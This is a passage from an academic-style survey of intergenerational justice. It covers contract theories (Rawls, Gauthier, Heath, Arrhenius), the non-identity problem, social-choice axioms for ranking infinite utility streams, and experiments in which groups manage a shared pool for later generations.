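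The revised argument doesn't rely on affection, and the fallback gives no party an advantage over another, since none of them knows how much their ancestors left. But Partridge's worry about motivation remains. Real people know when they live, and nobody born later can punish them for saving too little. Rawls tells them what they owe Carol, but his argument gives a selfish person no reason to provide it.

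### A bargain between people who know their positions

David Gauthier tried to supply that reason in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that self-interested people who know exactly who they are would find it rational to accept moral limits on what they do. *Glaucon's Problem* quotes his remark that morality "arises from market failure". People need morality where pursuing their own gain leaves everyone worse off than cooperating would, and they have to agree on how to divide the extra benefit that cooperation brings.

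His rule for dividing it is minimax relative concession. If c is the most a person could claim, d is what she starts with and u is what she gets, her relative concession is

(c − u)/(c − d)

The bargainers choose the outcome at which the largest such concession is as small as possible. In the original clinic example, each doctor starts from a utility of 0 and can claim 1. The rule gives each of them 0.618, so each concedes 38% of their claim. The rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, described by what people give up instead of what they gain. Gauthier initially suggested that it followed from rational choice alone. According to Joseph Heath's *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), Gauthier later withdrew that suggestion.

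The result depends heavily on d. Lehning warns in *Right Constraints?* that any unfairness in the starting position is likely to carry through the bargaining into the outcome. Gauthier therefore rejected a starting position based on threats. He adapted John Locke's proviso, under which people may not better themselves by making others worse off, except as needed to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The hot-dog vendor would gain nothing from her loudspeaker under this condition.

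Gauthier's contract binds only people who can gain from each other, and it is hard to see what Carol can offer to someone who dies before her birth. The proviso therefore may not protect her from inheriting a ruined world, even though it seems to.

### Later generations can't repay or retaliate

People alive now can enrich or impoverish those who live in 200 years, who can do nothing to them in return. Philosophers call this the non-reciprocity problem. The imbalance is permanent, whereas power among contemporaries can shift.

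Gauthier's rational bargainers cooperate only if others do. Sauvé (1995) objects in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations* that if each generation will save only when the previous one has saved, none will ever start. Stephen Gardiner makes a related argument in *A Contract on Future Generations?* and concludes that generations face a harder problem than the prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if both keep silent than if both betray. The first generation to save, however, gives something up and gets nothing back even if all the others cooperate.

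People who are not yet born arguably already benefit the living, though this gives them no bargaining power. Investors paid for the Channel Tunnel partly because they expected decades of tolls from people who had not yet been born, and governments borrow on the assumption that future taxpayers will exist. The living therefore have a reason to want successors who can pay. But those successors can't refuse the loan, and lenders can be repaid even if the successors are miserable.

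### Chains of overlapping lives

Gauthier's own answer was that generations overlap. Everyone deals with some people who are older and some who are younger, so a chain of cooperation connects people who never meet. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 1999) illustrates this with a family. You want your daughter to look after you in old age. She will later depend on a nephew of yours who isn't born yet, and he will look after her only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If you spend that money, she will have to save for her own old age and won't look after you. If paying for care would cost you more than £10,000, you do better to set the money aside. In effect, the nephew can penalize you for spending it, even if you die before he is born.

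Heath turned this into a repeated game. In Arrhenius's simplified version, four people are alive in each twenty-year period, one from each generation, and each lives for four periods. If x of them cooperate, each cooperator gets 2x and everyone else gets 2x + 3, so each person gets 3 if nobody cooperates.

People in their last period never cooperate, because nobody can punish them afterwards. The three younger people cooperate as long as everyone has followed this pattern, and stop for good if anyone breaks it. Each of them gets 6 per period, and the oldest person gets 9, so a lifetime is worth 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27. Someone who refuses to cooperate in their first period gets 7 in that period and 3 in each of the three later periods, for a total of 16.

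Now suppose the players are growing corn, and those alive in the first period can use a fertilizer that raises that period's harvest but destroys the soil from the fifth period onwards. People in the fourth period know there will be no later cooperation to lose, so they stop cooperating. People in the third period foresee this and stop too, and so on back to the first period, where everyone gets 3, less than they would have got without the fertilizer. Heath concludes that every generation can threaten all the earlier ones, and that each generation must choose an investment policy that it expects all later generations to accept.

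Some Canadian baby boomers wanted to leave the national pension plan, which Heath offers as a real example of such unravelling. He thinks they had paid in so little that they expected younger workers to refuse to make up the difference, which gave them a reason to leave first. Pensions are a favourable case for cooperation between generations, though, because the people who might refuse are alive while the older ones still need their money. Even there, Heath (2025) points out in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* that only the system for supporting retired people is cooperation between generations. The other parts of a pension pool risks among people of roughly the same age.

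### How small the guarantee can get

Heath reasons backwards from the last period in which cooperation is worthwhile, and Arrhenius doubts that this kind of reasoning is reliable. The same method seems to prove that a teacher can't set a surprise exam next week, even though teachers do set them. The exam can't be on Friday, because by then the students would expect it. With Friday ruled out, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back through the week.

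In his main objection, he accepts Heath's method for the sake of argument. Cooperation collapses only if the damage eliminates the gains from cooperating for so long that nobody alive just before it begins will live to see them return. In this model, that requires at least three periods of useless soil. People can leave their successors much worse off with less damage than that. The table shows how people born later fare under each version of the fertilizer.

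| Effect of the fertilizer | Does cooperation survive? | Lifetime utility of someone born later |
|---|---|---|
| None used | Yes | 27 |
| Destroys the soil for good from the fifth period | No | 12 |
| Destroys the soil in the fifth period only | Yes | 22 for those hit hardest |
| Leaves cooperation barely worthwhile from the fifth period | Yes | Just over 12 |
| Also ruins life without cooperation, which falls from 3 to 0 per period, while cooperation yields 1 | Yes | About 4 |

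In the third row, the people who live through the bad period still have good harvests to come. Someone born just before that period gets 22 by cooperating and at most 14 by refusing, so cooperating is the better choice. In Arrhenius's payoffs, the four people alive when the fertilizer is used gain a total of 10, and the next four lose a total of 18. A later generation can then use the fertilizer again.

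The fourth row shows that the threat guarantees later people only an arbitrarily small amount more than the state of nature, because they will cooperate for any gain at all. In the last row, the earlier generation worsens the state of nature itself by emptying the rivers and forests, so people born later have to cooperate to survive. Their lives are then a third as good as life without any cooperation was before. Bargaining often has the problem that one side can manipulate the fallback, but here the other side can't do the same because it doesn't exist yet.

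Heath replies that later generations might refuse unfair terms as well as ruinous ones. He suggests choosing among the possible patterns of cooperation by imagining a bargain between all generations, which would share the gains roughly equally. But Arrhenius asks why earlier people should expect their descendants to reject an unfair deal that is still better than none. Unlike Nash's players, people who haven't been born can't commit themselves to carrying out a threat. Arrhenius adds that if the imagined bargain is what produces the fair result, one might as well appeal to it directly and leave out the threats. Heath's reply gives up the derivation of fairness from self-interest that Gauthier promised.

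I think Arrhenius is right about the contract for mutual advantage. Because each generation overlaps with the next, living people have a selfish reason to avoid complete and lasting ruin, but hardly any selfish reason to leave future people better off than that.

### When the choice decides who is born

The other main objection would apply even if the unborn could retaliate. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive. The European Commission has estimated that more than a million babies may owe their existence to the Erasmus student exchange programme. A policy on energy or land use would also change who meets whom, and eventually lead to an entirely different population. Derek Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem.

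Suppose the living can choose between two policies. Policy A leads to a set of people whose welfare is 5, and policy B leads to different people whose welfare is 8. If the living choose A, Carol is born with a welfare of 5. She would never have existed under B, so choosing A did not lower her welfare from 8 to 5. None of these future people would exist under both policies, so none of them can compare their own utility under A and B.

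Many philosophers hold that an act harms a person only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. On this view, policy A harms nobody. Gauthier's proviso does not forbid the policy either, because the living have bettered themselves without making anyone worse off. The proviso might still protect someone who is injured by pollution and would have existed anyway, but few people in the distant future are in that position.

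Bargaining theory needs a disagreement point, so a theorist might use non-existence, with a utility of 0. If only people who will actually exist count as users, Carol then gains 5 from policy A, and she would gain something from any life worth living. Bargaining then guarantees her only a life slightly better than non-existence, which is close to what it guarantees the living when the fallback is extinction.

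The result is stranger if everyone who might exist counts, because the Nash solution can then give a worse future the same chance as a good one. Let p be the probability of choosing policy A, and suppose each policy leads to the same number of people. With one person from each side, the Nash solution maximizes 5p × 8(1 − p), which gives p = 1/2, and p stays the same if both groups grow equally. The egalitarian solution sets 5p equal to 8(1 − p), which gives policy A a probability of 0.62 to make up for its lower welfare. If policy A led to ten times as many people as policy B, the Nash solution would choose it with probability 0.91.

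These results follow from treating a chance to exist as a benefit that possible people can claim. But the possible people who lose the coin toss will never exist, so the procedure cannot be fair to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls it implausible that anyone has a right to exist.

A living person can say how she ranks a world in which she was never born, and one could use lotteries to put a number on that preference. Kosoy's fallbacks, which refer to worlds without particular people, need only a ranking of this kind. But the number measures her preference between worlds, not how well off she would have been in a world that did not contain her. Asking people after they are born doesn't help choose between policies either. If people are glad to be alive, those born under policy A will prefer A and those born under policy B will prefer B, so whichever policy is chosen,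 everyone it creates will approve of it.

Heath writes that the non-identity problem "does not arise" in his model, since the living avoid ruinous policies out of self-interest, not because they owe anything to posterity. He is right, because a selfish person doesn't need to compare two possible lives for Carol. Relying on self-interest also means that Carol gets only what she receives through the chain of overlapping generations, which is almost nothing in Arrhenius's examples.

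### A minimum that does not depend on comparison

Parfit himself did not conclude that policy A is acceptable. He imagined two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. The first tests pregnant women and treats the fetus for a rare condition that would otherwise cause a handicap. The second tests women before they conceive and advises those who carry the condition to wait at least two months while a harmless treatment clears it. Both would prevent the same number of handicaps. Parfit thought it made no moral difference that cancelling the first would make particular children worse off, while cancelling the second would change which children are born.

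If he is right, a future person's claim can't always rest on what would otherwise have happened to her. One alternative measures harm against a fixed threshold. On this view, the living wrong Carol if her life falls below the level everyone is owed and they could have avoided creating her, even if she is glad to be alive. With a threshold of 6, policy A wrongs the people it creates and policy B doesn't.

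This guarantees Carol at least the threshold level. Some philosophers would set that level at the ability to meet basic needs, and under Rawls's principle it would be the conditions for just institutions. But the guarantee doesn't come from the bargain, and someone has to choose its level. It also doesn't help choose between policies that keep everyone above the threshold. If the threshold is 4, neither policy wrongs anyone, and this account of harm gives no reason to favour the people at 8 over those at 5. The account also misses harms that leave their victims above the threshold, such as the theft of a rich man's spare car. Most defenders therefore keep the ordinary comparison for people who would exist whichever policy is chosen.

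Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, instead argues that parents owe their children a decent life and the means to provide one for the grandchildren. If the parents use up those means, they wrong children who already exist, because the children must then fail their own children or go without. This argument doesn't require comparing Carol's life with her non-existence. The guarantee to later generations is as strong as the parents' duty to their children, which can be far stronger than the threats in Heath's chain. But Howarth assumes a moral duty to one's children, the kind of duty that a contract between selfish people was meant to explain.

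### Representatives of positions

The parties to a contract can also be positions instead of particular people. One representative speaks for whoever is born in the next century, just as a lawyer might act for the future members of a pension fund without knowing their names. If that position has a utility of 5 under policy A and 8 under policy B, the representative can compare the two policies, which no individual could do. Rawls comes close to this when he asks representatives of the least advantaged in each generation to settle the rate of saving. Proposals for public trustees or offices for future generations use the same idea, and experimenters have given volunteers a similar role.

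How much the position gets still depends on the fallback. Suppose the living get 10 under policy A and 8 under policy B.

| Procedure | Choice | Future position gets |
|---|---|---|
| If talks fail, the living choose alone | A | 5 |
| If talks fail, both positions get 4, and they use the Nash solution | B | 8 |
| Parties choose without knowing which position they will have | B | 8 |

In the first row, the living would choose A on their own and would lose 2 by accepting B, so they refuse, and the representative gets nothing for Carol even by stating her interests perfectly. In the second row, policy A gives gains of 6 and 1, with a product of 6, while policy B gives gains of 4 and 4, with a product of 16. In the third row, the parties choose B however cautious they are, because it has both the higher average and the better worst case.

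A large guarantee is therefore possible, provided a constitution or a veil of ignorance prevents the living from controlling the fallback. I think this is the most promising reply, though it requires the living to accept an arrangement they have the power to refuse. Gauthier's readers wanted to know why the living should accept it, and the representative has no answer that appeals only to the interests of the living.

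Positions are also harder to define when their number can vary. If policy A leads to ten billion people and policy B to five billion, the contract must specify whether five billion positions are empty under B or never existed. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, identify a related gap in theories like Rawls's. These theories derive principles from beliefs that "we all" share, but consulting those beliefs requires first deciding who "we" are.

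## Ranking outcomes for an endless line of generations

A contract between positions requires a list of those positions. Economists who study long-run policy list generation 1, generation 2, and so on without end. Each generation is one participant, and an outcome is an infinite list of utilities (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), which they call a utility stream. If Carol belongs to generation 3, x₃ is her generation's utility. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, explains that assuming an endless future avoids planning around an unknown final date. Most of this work also assumes that utilities are comparable between generations and lie between fixed limits, here 0 and 1, and that the population stays constant.

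The task is to rank the streams. Comparable utilities remove the obstacle in Arrow's theorem, but the length of the list creates new ones.

### Two requirements that conflict

*Strong Pareto* requires one stream to rank above another if it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. *Finite anonymity* requires that swapping the utilities of two generations produce an equally good stream. Repeated swaps extend this to any rearrangement of finitely many generations, so the ranking can't favour the living just because they come first.

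Adding up utilities satisfies both requirements when the number of generations is finite. For an endless line, the sums of (1, 1, 1, …) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) are both infinite, although everyone is better off in the first stream. The long-run average distinguishes these two streams, but it doesn't change if a million generations gain and the rest stay the same.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied whether any ranking could avoid impatience. He presented a result, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, that no continuous ranking satisfies both requirements. A ranking is continuous if a stream's place in it can't jump when no generation's utility changes by more than a tiny amount.

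An example shows the conflict. Two streams share an endless list made up of the blocks 1/2; then 1/3, 2/3; then 1/4, 2/4, 3/4; and so on. The high stream has a 1 before this list and the low stream has a 0, so strong Pareto ranks the high stream above the low one. Suppose generation 1 and everyone in the block of hundredths each lose 0.01 in the high stream. Generation 1 then has 0.99, and the block runs from 0 to 0.98. In the low stream, generation 1 has 0 and the block runs from 0.01 to 0.99. These are the same hundred numbers in a different order, and the rest of the two streams is identical, so finite anonymity makes them equally good. Choosing a later block gives the same result with a smaller loss per generation, so arbitrarily small losses can turn a strict ranking into a tie.

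One could give up continuity. In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) calls it a rather technical condition that is controversial for infinite streams because it depends on how one measures the distance between two of them.

### Why no welfare function satisfies both

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that giving up continuity doesn't help if the ranking has to come from a social welfare function, which gives each stream a number, higher for better streams. The proof needs only two utility levels, 0 and 1.

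1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, …, and label each generation with the next fraction on the list.
2. Pick any number r between 0 and 1, whether or not it is a fraction. The base stream for r gives 1 to every generation whose label is below r and 0 to everyone else. The raised stream for r is the same, except that the earliest generation with 0 now gets 1. By strong Pareto, the raised stream has a higher number than the base stream, so there is a gap between the two numbers.
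3. Pick a larger number s. The base stream for s gives 1 to everyone who had 1 in the base stream for r, and also to infinitely many generations with labels between r and s. By finite anonymity, one of these additions is worth as much as the single addition in the raised stream for r. The others make the base stream for s strictly better than the raised stream for r.
4. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, and no two gaps overlap.
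5. Every gap contains a fraction, so each r has a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, because no list can contain all of those numbers. The welfare function therefore can't exist.

Diamond's theorem follows from this one because, as Lauwers explains, a welfare function can represent any continuous and complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto.

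### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A ranking can order streams without assigning each one a number. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking, one that compares every pair of streams, can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

Lauwers describes one way to obtain such a ranking by comparing the total utility of the first t generations at every horizon t. For example, the stream P = (0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) has a higher total than Q = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) at every odd horizon and a lower total at every even one. A complete ranking requires a choice of whether the odd or the even horizons are decisive, and a consistent choice for every other way of splitting the horizons in two. Mathematicians call a collection of decisive sets chosen this way a free ultrafilter if it contains no finite set. They can prove that free ultrafilters exist by assuming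 the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them, but they can't specify one.

William Zame (2007) and Lauwers (2010) showed that other methods have the same problem. Lauwers proved that any complete ranking that satisfies both requirements would produce a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers. Every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside this collection and others outside it. No one can describe such a collection explicitly, so no one can explicitly describe the ranking either. The result holds even if utilities are only 0 or 1 and the ranking may ignore improvements that reach only finitely many generations.

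Lauwers concludes that Svensson's proof barely helps anyone decide how to rank streams. It also gives Carol no guarantee in practice, since she couldn't check whether a decision followed the ranking.

Weakening the Pareto requirement further helps only in special cases. Suppose the requirement is only that one stream ranks above another when every generation is better off in it. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 upwards, ranking streams by their worst-off generation works. If utilities can be anything from 0 to 1, that ranking treats (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) and (0, 0, 0, …) as equal, although every generation is better off in the first. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) restates Dubey's 2011 proof that no explicit complete ranking can meet this requirement on such a range while treating generations equally, and extends the proof to a slightly stronger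 Pareto condition.

Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, require a ranking to count gains as an improvement only when the share of generations that gain approaches 100%. They find that an explicit numerical ranking meeting this requirement exists if and only if there are finitely many utility levels. With finitely many levels, each gain has a minimum size, so gains to almost all generations raise a version of the long-run average. But this Pareto condition allows a ranking to give no weight to gains to half of all generations.

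### Discounting

Anyone who wants an explicit ranking therefore has to give up completeness, anonymity or part of Pareto. Discounting gives up anonymity. It scores a stream as

(1 − α) × [u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …]

where α is between 0 and 1 and u is a function that never decreases. The factor (1 − α) makes the weights add up to 1.

Tjalling Koopmans derived this formula from five axioms, none of which is explicitly about impatience. Three require that small changes don't make the ranking jump, that a stream at least as good for everyone ranks at least as high, and that generation 1's utility matters in at least one comparison. Independence requires that trade-offs within one group of generations don't depend on what the others get. Stationarity requires that if two streams have the same first period, removing it doesn't change their order. Roughly, independence leads to a weighted sum,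 and stationarity makes each weight a fixed multiple of the one before. If that multiple were 1 or more, the weights would add up to infinity.

With α = 0.95, generation 101 has 0.6% of generation 1's weight. Lauwers uses a forest to show that such weighting can favor destroying a resource. In one plan, the first n generations hold back and get 0.1 each, the next n cut the trees at full speed and get 1 each, and everyone afterwards gets 0. In the other, every generation cuts moderately and gets 0.25. If u(x) = x and α = 0.95, destroying the forest scores highest when n = 16, at 0.302, compared with 0.25 for keeping it. Raising α to 0.99 only delays the destruction from the 32nd generation to the 158th.

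Small changes in the discount rate also have large effects. Lauwers cites figures showing that at 1.4% a year, a dollar invested for people 200 years from now has to return at least $16 to be worthwhile, while at 2.7% it has to return $206.

Koopmans himself preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations equally. In his Nobel lecture, he wrote that denying distant generations permanently higher consumption was perhaps "a pity, but not a sin", because providing it would take too much from the present. This defence is reasonable if later generations will be richer anyway, but it doesn't justify destroying the forest, which would leave them with nothing.

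Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra's *sustainable discounted utilitarianism* addresses this case. It works like ordinary discounting while the future is better off than the present, but gives a generation no weight if it is better off than its future. Destroying the forest scores 0 because everyone who benefits is better off than the people who come after them. A generation's own gain therefore can't justify making its successors poorer than itself. However, the rule scores (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) no higher than a stream of zeros, since each generation in it is better off than its future.

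### Overtaking and leximin

Overtaking ranks one stream at least as high as another if, from some horizon onwards, the first stream's running total is never lower than the second's. This rule satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, but it is incomplete because it can't rank P against Q. No welfare function can represent it, as Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*.

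It gives later generations a strong guarantee but doesn't protect the present one. Moving from (1, 0.5, 0.5, …) to (0, 0.51, 0.51, …) takes everything from generation 1 and gives each later generation 0.01 more, and the second stream has the higher total once 101 later generations have benefited.

Overtaking also still slightly favours earlier generations. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), although swapping each pair of neighbours turns one into the other. A stronger anonymity axiom could require indifference between them, but Lauwers shows that it would conflict with stationarity and strong Pareto. Under that axiom, (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) would be as good as both streams, because swapping generations 1 and 2 turns it into the first. It and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) both start with 0, so by stationarity they would remain equally good without that 0, as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 1,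 0, …). Since (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, …) under the axiom, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) would be too. But strong Pareto ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because generation 1 is better off and every other generation is equally well off.

Leximin can also rank streams, by comparing their worst-off generations first. Lauwers uses three streams that all eventually stay at 0.5 forever to illustrate how leximin differs from adding.

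| Stream before it reaches 0.5 | Rank by total | Rank by leximin |
|---|---|---|
| 3,001 generations at 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2,000 generations at 0.2 | Equal 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 generations at 0.1, then 1,000 at 0.3 | Equal 1 | 3 |

Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2007) show that adding an equity axiom to strong Pareto and finite anonymity singles out an infinite version of leximin. In Lauwers's survey, the axiom is that narrowing the gap between a rich and a poor generation never makes a stream worse, however much the rich generation loses. Leximin protects the worst-off generation more strongly than the other rules do. It also rules out the first round of saving that Rawls wanted to allow and, like overtaking, leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

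### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

The Nash product also extends to endless lists. *Characterizing the Nash social welfare relation for infinite utility streams* (Cato, 2009) gives two axiomatic characterizations of an infinite-horizon version. Multiplying all the utilities together doesn't give a useful score, because the product shrinks to 0 even if every generation gets 0.9. Lauwers describes a general method that works for products as well as sums. It uses a rule for finite groups to compare the first T generations, and ranks one stream at least as high as another if that comparison favours it and no later generation does worse under it. If every gain is positive, the resulting ranking inherits anonymity and strong Pareto from the product, though it isn't complete.

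The product still needs less comparability than a sum, but it needs a fallback for every generation. In the finite problem, *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) sets each player's fallback to zero and assumes that every agreement gives each player more than zero. Without this assumption, a single generation with no gain in an endless line would make the product 0 at every later horizon, and an improvement that reaches only finitely many other generations would then not affect the ranking.

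The Nash solution guarantees each person at least 1/n of their largest possible gain, but this fraction also approaches zero as more generations are added. No rule can avoid this when the supply is fixed, since an equal share for each of infinitely many generations would be zero.

### Giving the long run its own weight

*An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1996) replaces anonymity with two weaker axioms, which rule out a *dictatorship of the present* and a *dictatorship of the future*. A ranking is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever one stream ranks above another, there is a date such that no changes to either stream after it could reverse the result. It is a dictatorship of the future if changes confined to early enough generations never affect the result.

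Discounting fails because generations far enough in the future have almost no weight, even taken together. The long-run average fails because it gives no weight to any finite number of generations. Chichilnisky adds the two kinds of rule together, so that neither the present nor the future alone dictates the result. She proves that every continuous ranking that satisfies her axioms and independence has this form.

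Suppose stream A gives 1 for 100 periods and 0 afterwards, while stream B gives 0 for 100 periods and 1 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, their scores are about 0.994 and 0.006. If half the weight goes to the long-run limit, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, the scores become 0.497 and 0.503. B wins narrowly, and would lose if the limit had less than 49.7% of the weight. The axioms require this weight to be positive but don't fix its size.

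| Rule | A or B? | Destroy or keep the forest? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 0.95 | A | Destroy | Anonymity |
| Sustainable discounting at 0.95 | B | Keep | Anonymity and part of Pareto |
| Overtaking | B | Keep | Completeness |
| Leximin | B | Keep | Completeness |
| Nash product, fallback of 0 | B | Keep | Completeness, and Pareto if a gain is zero |
| Chichilnisky, half the weight on the long run | B | Keep | Anonymity and stationarity |

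Chichilnisky's criterion protects the distant future as a whole but gives little protection to any particular generation in it. Suppose a policy lowers utility from 1 to 0 for a thousand generations, the 200th through the 1,199th, and the world then recovers. The long-run limit doesn't change, so the loss lowers only the discounted part of the criterion. With the weights above, a gain of 0.0008 to generation 1 would be enough to justify the policy. If Carol lives in the 200th generation, the criterion protects her hardly more than discounting alone would.

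The criterion can also make plans unstable, because it violates stationarity. If the long run has 49.5% of the weight, A beats B by 0.502 to 0.498. If both streams are delayed by one period of zero utility, B wins by 0.498 to 0.477, because the delay shrinks the discounted part and leaves the limit unchanged. A generation could therefore choose B for its successors, who would switch to A if they applied the same rule from their own starting point.

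Lauwers raises a further problem with streams that have no long-run limit, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …). Extending the long-run part to all such streams in the way the theorem requires again needs an object that nobody can describe. One can restrict the criterion to streams that settle down, or use the lowest level to which a stream keeps returning, though that level doesn't add up across streams as the theorem requires.

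The long-run part of Chichilnisky's criterion has no effect if no positive level of consumption can be sustained. She reports a result by Geoffrey Heal for a resource that people can only use up. They cannot consume a positive amount of it forever, so her criterion recommends the same path as discounting. If people also value the stock that remains, the best path leaves some of it unused.

In *Avoiding extinction*, Chichilnisky (2009) states that maximizing discounted utility under a long-run survival constraint is equivalent to maximizing a Chichilnisky criterion. A planner can therefore replace the weight on the long-run future, whose size is hard to justify, with the understandable requirement that no plan may end in extinction. This requirement guarantees that later generations exist, but it doesn't guarantee that they live well unless it also specifies a standard of living.

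### When the number of people varies

These rules match generation 3 in one stream with generation 3 in another. If one policy leads to five people per generation and another leads to ten, there is no natural way to match individuals. *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* therefore requires *strong anonymity*, under which any rearrangement, even one that moves infinitely many people, produces an equally good outcome.

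A serious drawback of this form of equality is that it can make two futures equally good even when good lives are much more common in one. Suppose 99 people in every 100 have good lives in one future, and only one in every 100 does in another. Both futures contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, so rearranging the people turns one future into the other. Strong anonymity therefore makes the two equally good, even though Carol would much prefer to live in the first, where her life would probably be good.

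### Ranking without a fallback

Of these rules, only the Nash product has a disagreement point. The theorems assume that someone ranks the streams and that everyone then follows the best available one, so they don't describe a negotiation that could fail.

The generations that control the resources therefore gain no advantage from that control. Adding utilities or using leximin selects a policy that gives the living and the future 8 each over one that gives the living 10 and the future 5, even if the living would have refused the equal policy in a bargain. The living also can't improve their position by making life without cooperation worse for their successors, as they could in Heath's chain of generations. And no one has to decide what utility non-existence would have for Carol.

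In exchange, the generations lose the guarantee, which every sensible bargain provides, that nobody ends up below the fallback. Overtaking reduced generation 1's utility from 1 to 0 regardless of what it could have secured by refusing. The rules that add utilities or identify the worst-off also require comparing the utilities of people who may live thousands of years apart. Bargaining over gains was designed to avoid such comparisons.

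In 1978, John Ferejohn and Talbot Page, whom Lauwers quotes, proposed keeping discounting but adding principles of equity as side conditions to rule out gross inequities. They thought the search for a fair discount rate was futile. A minimum utility for every generation, for example, would rule out destroying the forest and limit what generation 1 has to give up. Like the threshold in the contract theories, the minimum has to come from outside the ranking. Generation 1 would also have to respect it voluntarily, since later generations can't enforce it.

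## Experiments in which people decide for later groups

Researchers use games to test whether people will voluntarily hold back for later generations. Each "generation" is a small group of paid volunteers that inherits what earlier groups left and can't reward or punish them.

### A pool that one group can empty

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues introduced the intergenerational goods game. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20 of them as pay. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next group. If they take more, it stays empty and every later group earns nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

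A fair share is therefore 10 units. A purely selfish person takes 20, because whatever stays in the pool benefits only later groups.

The researchers started 20 pools in which people took what they liked. Most people (68%) took 10 units or less, but only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full. Two were full for the third group and none for the fourth. One greedy member is often enough to keep a pool from being full for the next group. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, they use 60 units.

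In another 20 pools, each of the five members proposed an amount, and all of them received the median (middle) proposal. All 20 pools stayed full until the game ended.

### Why the median vote works

The median vote limits what a selfish minority can do. If three people propose 10 and two propose 20, everyone gets 10 and the group uses exactly 50 units. Giving everyone the average proposal would fail, because the average is 14 and the group would use 70.

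Suppose each person has a 68% chance of choosing 10 and otherwise chooses 20. All five choose 10 in only 15% of groups, so free extraction usually empties the pool straight away. At least three choose 10 in 81% of groups, which is enough to make the median vote 10.

Voting also raised the share of people who chose 10 or less, to 88%. Hauser and colleagues attribute the increase to *conditional cooperators*, people who will hold back if others do. Without a vote, someone who takes 10 while her neighbour takes 20 gives up money and may still not save the pool. With a vote, everyone in her group gets the same amount, so nobody can exploit her restraint. When 88% of people are willing to hold back, almost 99% of groups have a majority who do.

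The rule still worked fairly well in harder conditions. Each 10-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take lowered the pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Lowering the chance that another group would follow by 10 percentage points reduced the pool's chance of survival by about 5 points.

### When a vote fails

Three purely selfish voters empty the pool whatever the other two want. In an ordinary public goods game, median voting leads even selfish people to cooperate because they share in the benefits, but here all the benefits of restraint go to people who have no vote.

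The vote can also use up a pool that would have refilled if people had chosen individually. If two people would take nothing and three would take 15 units each, they use 45 units in total and the pool refills. Under the median vote, all five get 15, which uses 75 units, and the pool does not refill.

A third cause of failure is a vote that doesn't bind everyone. In a further 20 pools, the median vote bound only three members, and the other two chose how much to take without knowing the result. If both took 20 units, the voters could save the pool only by taking at most 3 units each. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by randomly recombining their participants' choices. After 15 groups, 84% of pools with a full vote had survived, compared with 1.5% of those with a partial vote. The researchers compare the partial vote to the Kyoto protocol on climate change.

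Even the full vote offers limited protection over a long period, because an empty pool never recovers. If pools kept emptying at the simulated rate, half would be empty after about 60 groups.

### Repeating the voting experiment

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (2023), Balmford, Marino and Hauser ran the game again with online workers. The pool refilled if a group took no more than 40 units, but half the groups knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50.

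| What groups knew about the limit | Groups that preserved the pool, free extraction | Groups that preserved the pool, median vote |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 units | 2 of 12 (17%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Between 30 and 50 units | 3 of 13 (23%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |

Voting therefore helped even when people didn't know how much restraint the pool needed. Oliver Hauser worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, retested one result from each of 21 papers. Balmford and colleagues cite that project as evidence that median voting is robust.

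A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre about the 2014 study raised the question of whether voting makes more people feel responsible for the future or gives confidence to those who already do. Balmford and colleagues addressed part of this question by applying the median rule to the choices of people who had not voted. With a known limit, this raised the share of simulated groups that preserved the pool from 19% to 33%, far below the 90% in simulations based on real votes, so most of the improvement came from people choosing differently when they voted. With an uncertain limit, the rule alone raised the share from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% for real votes.

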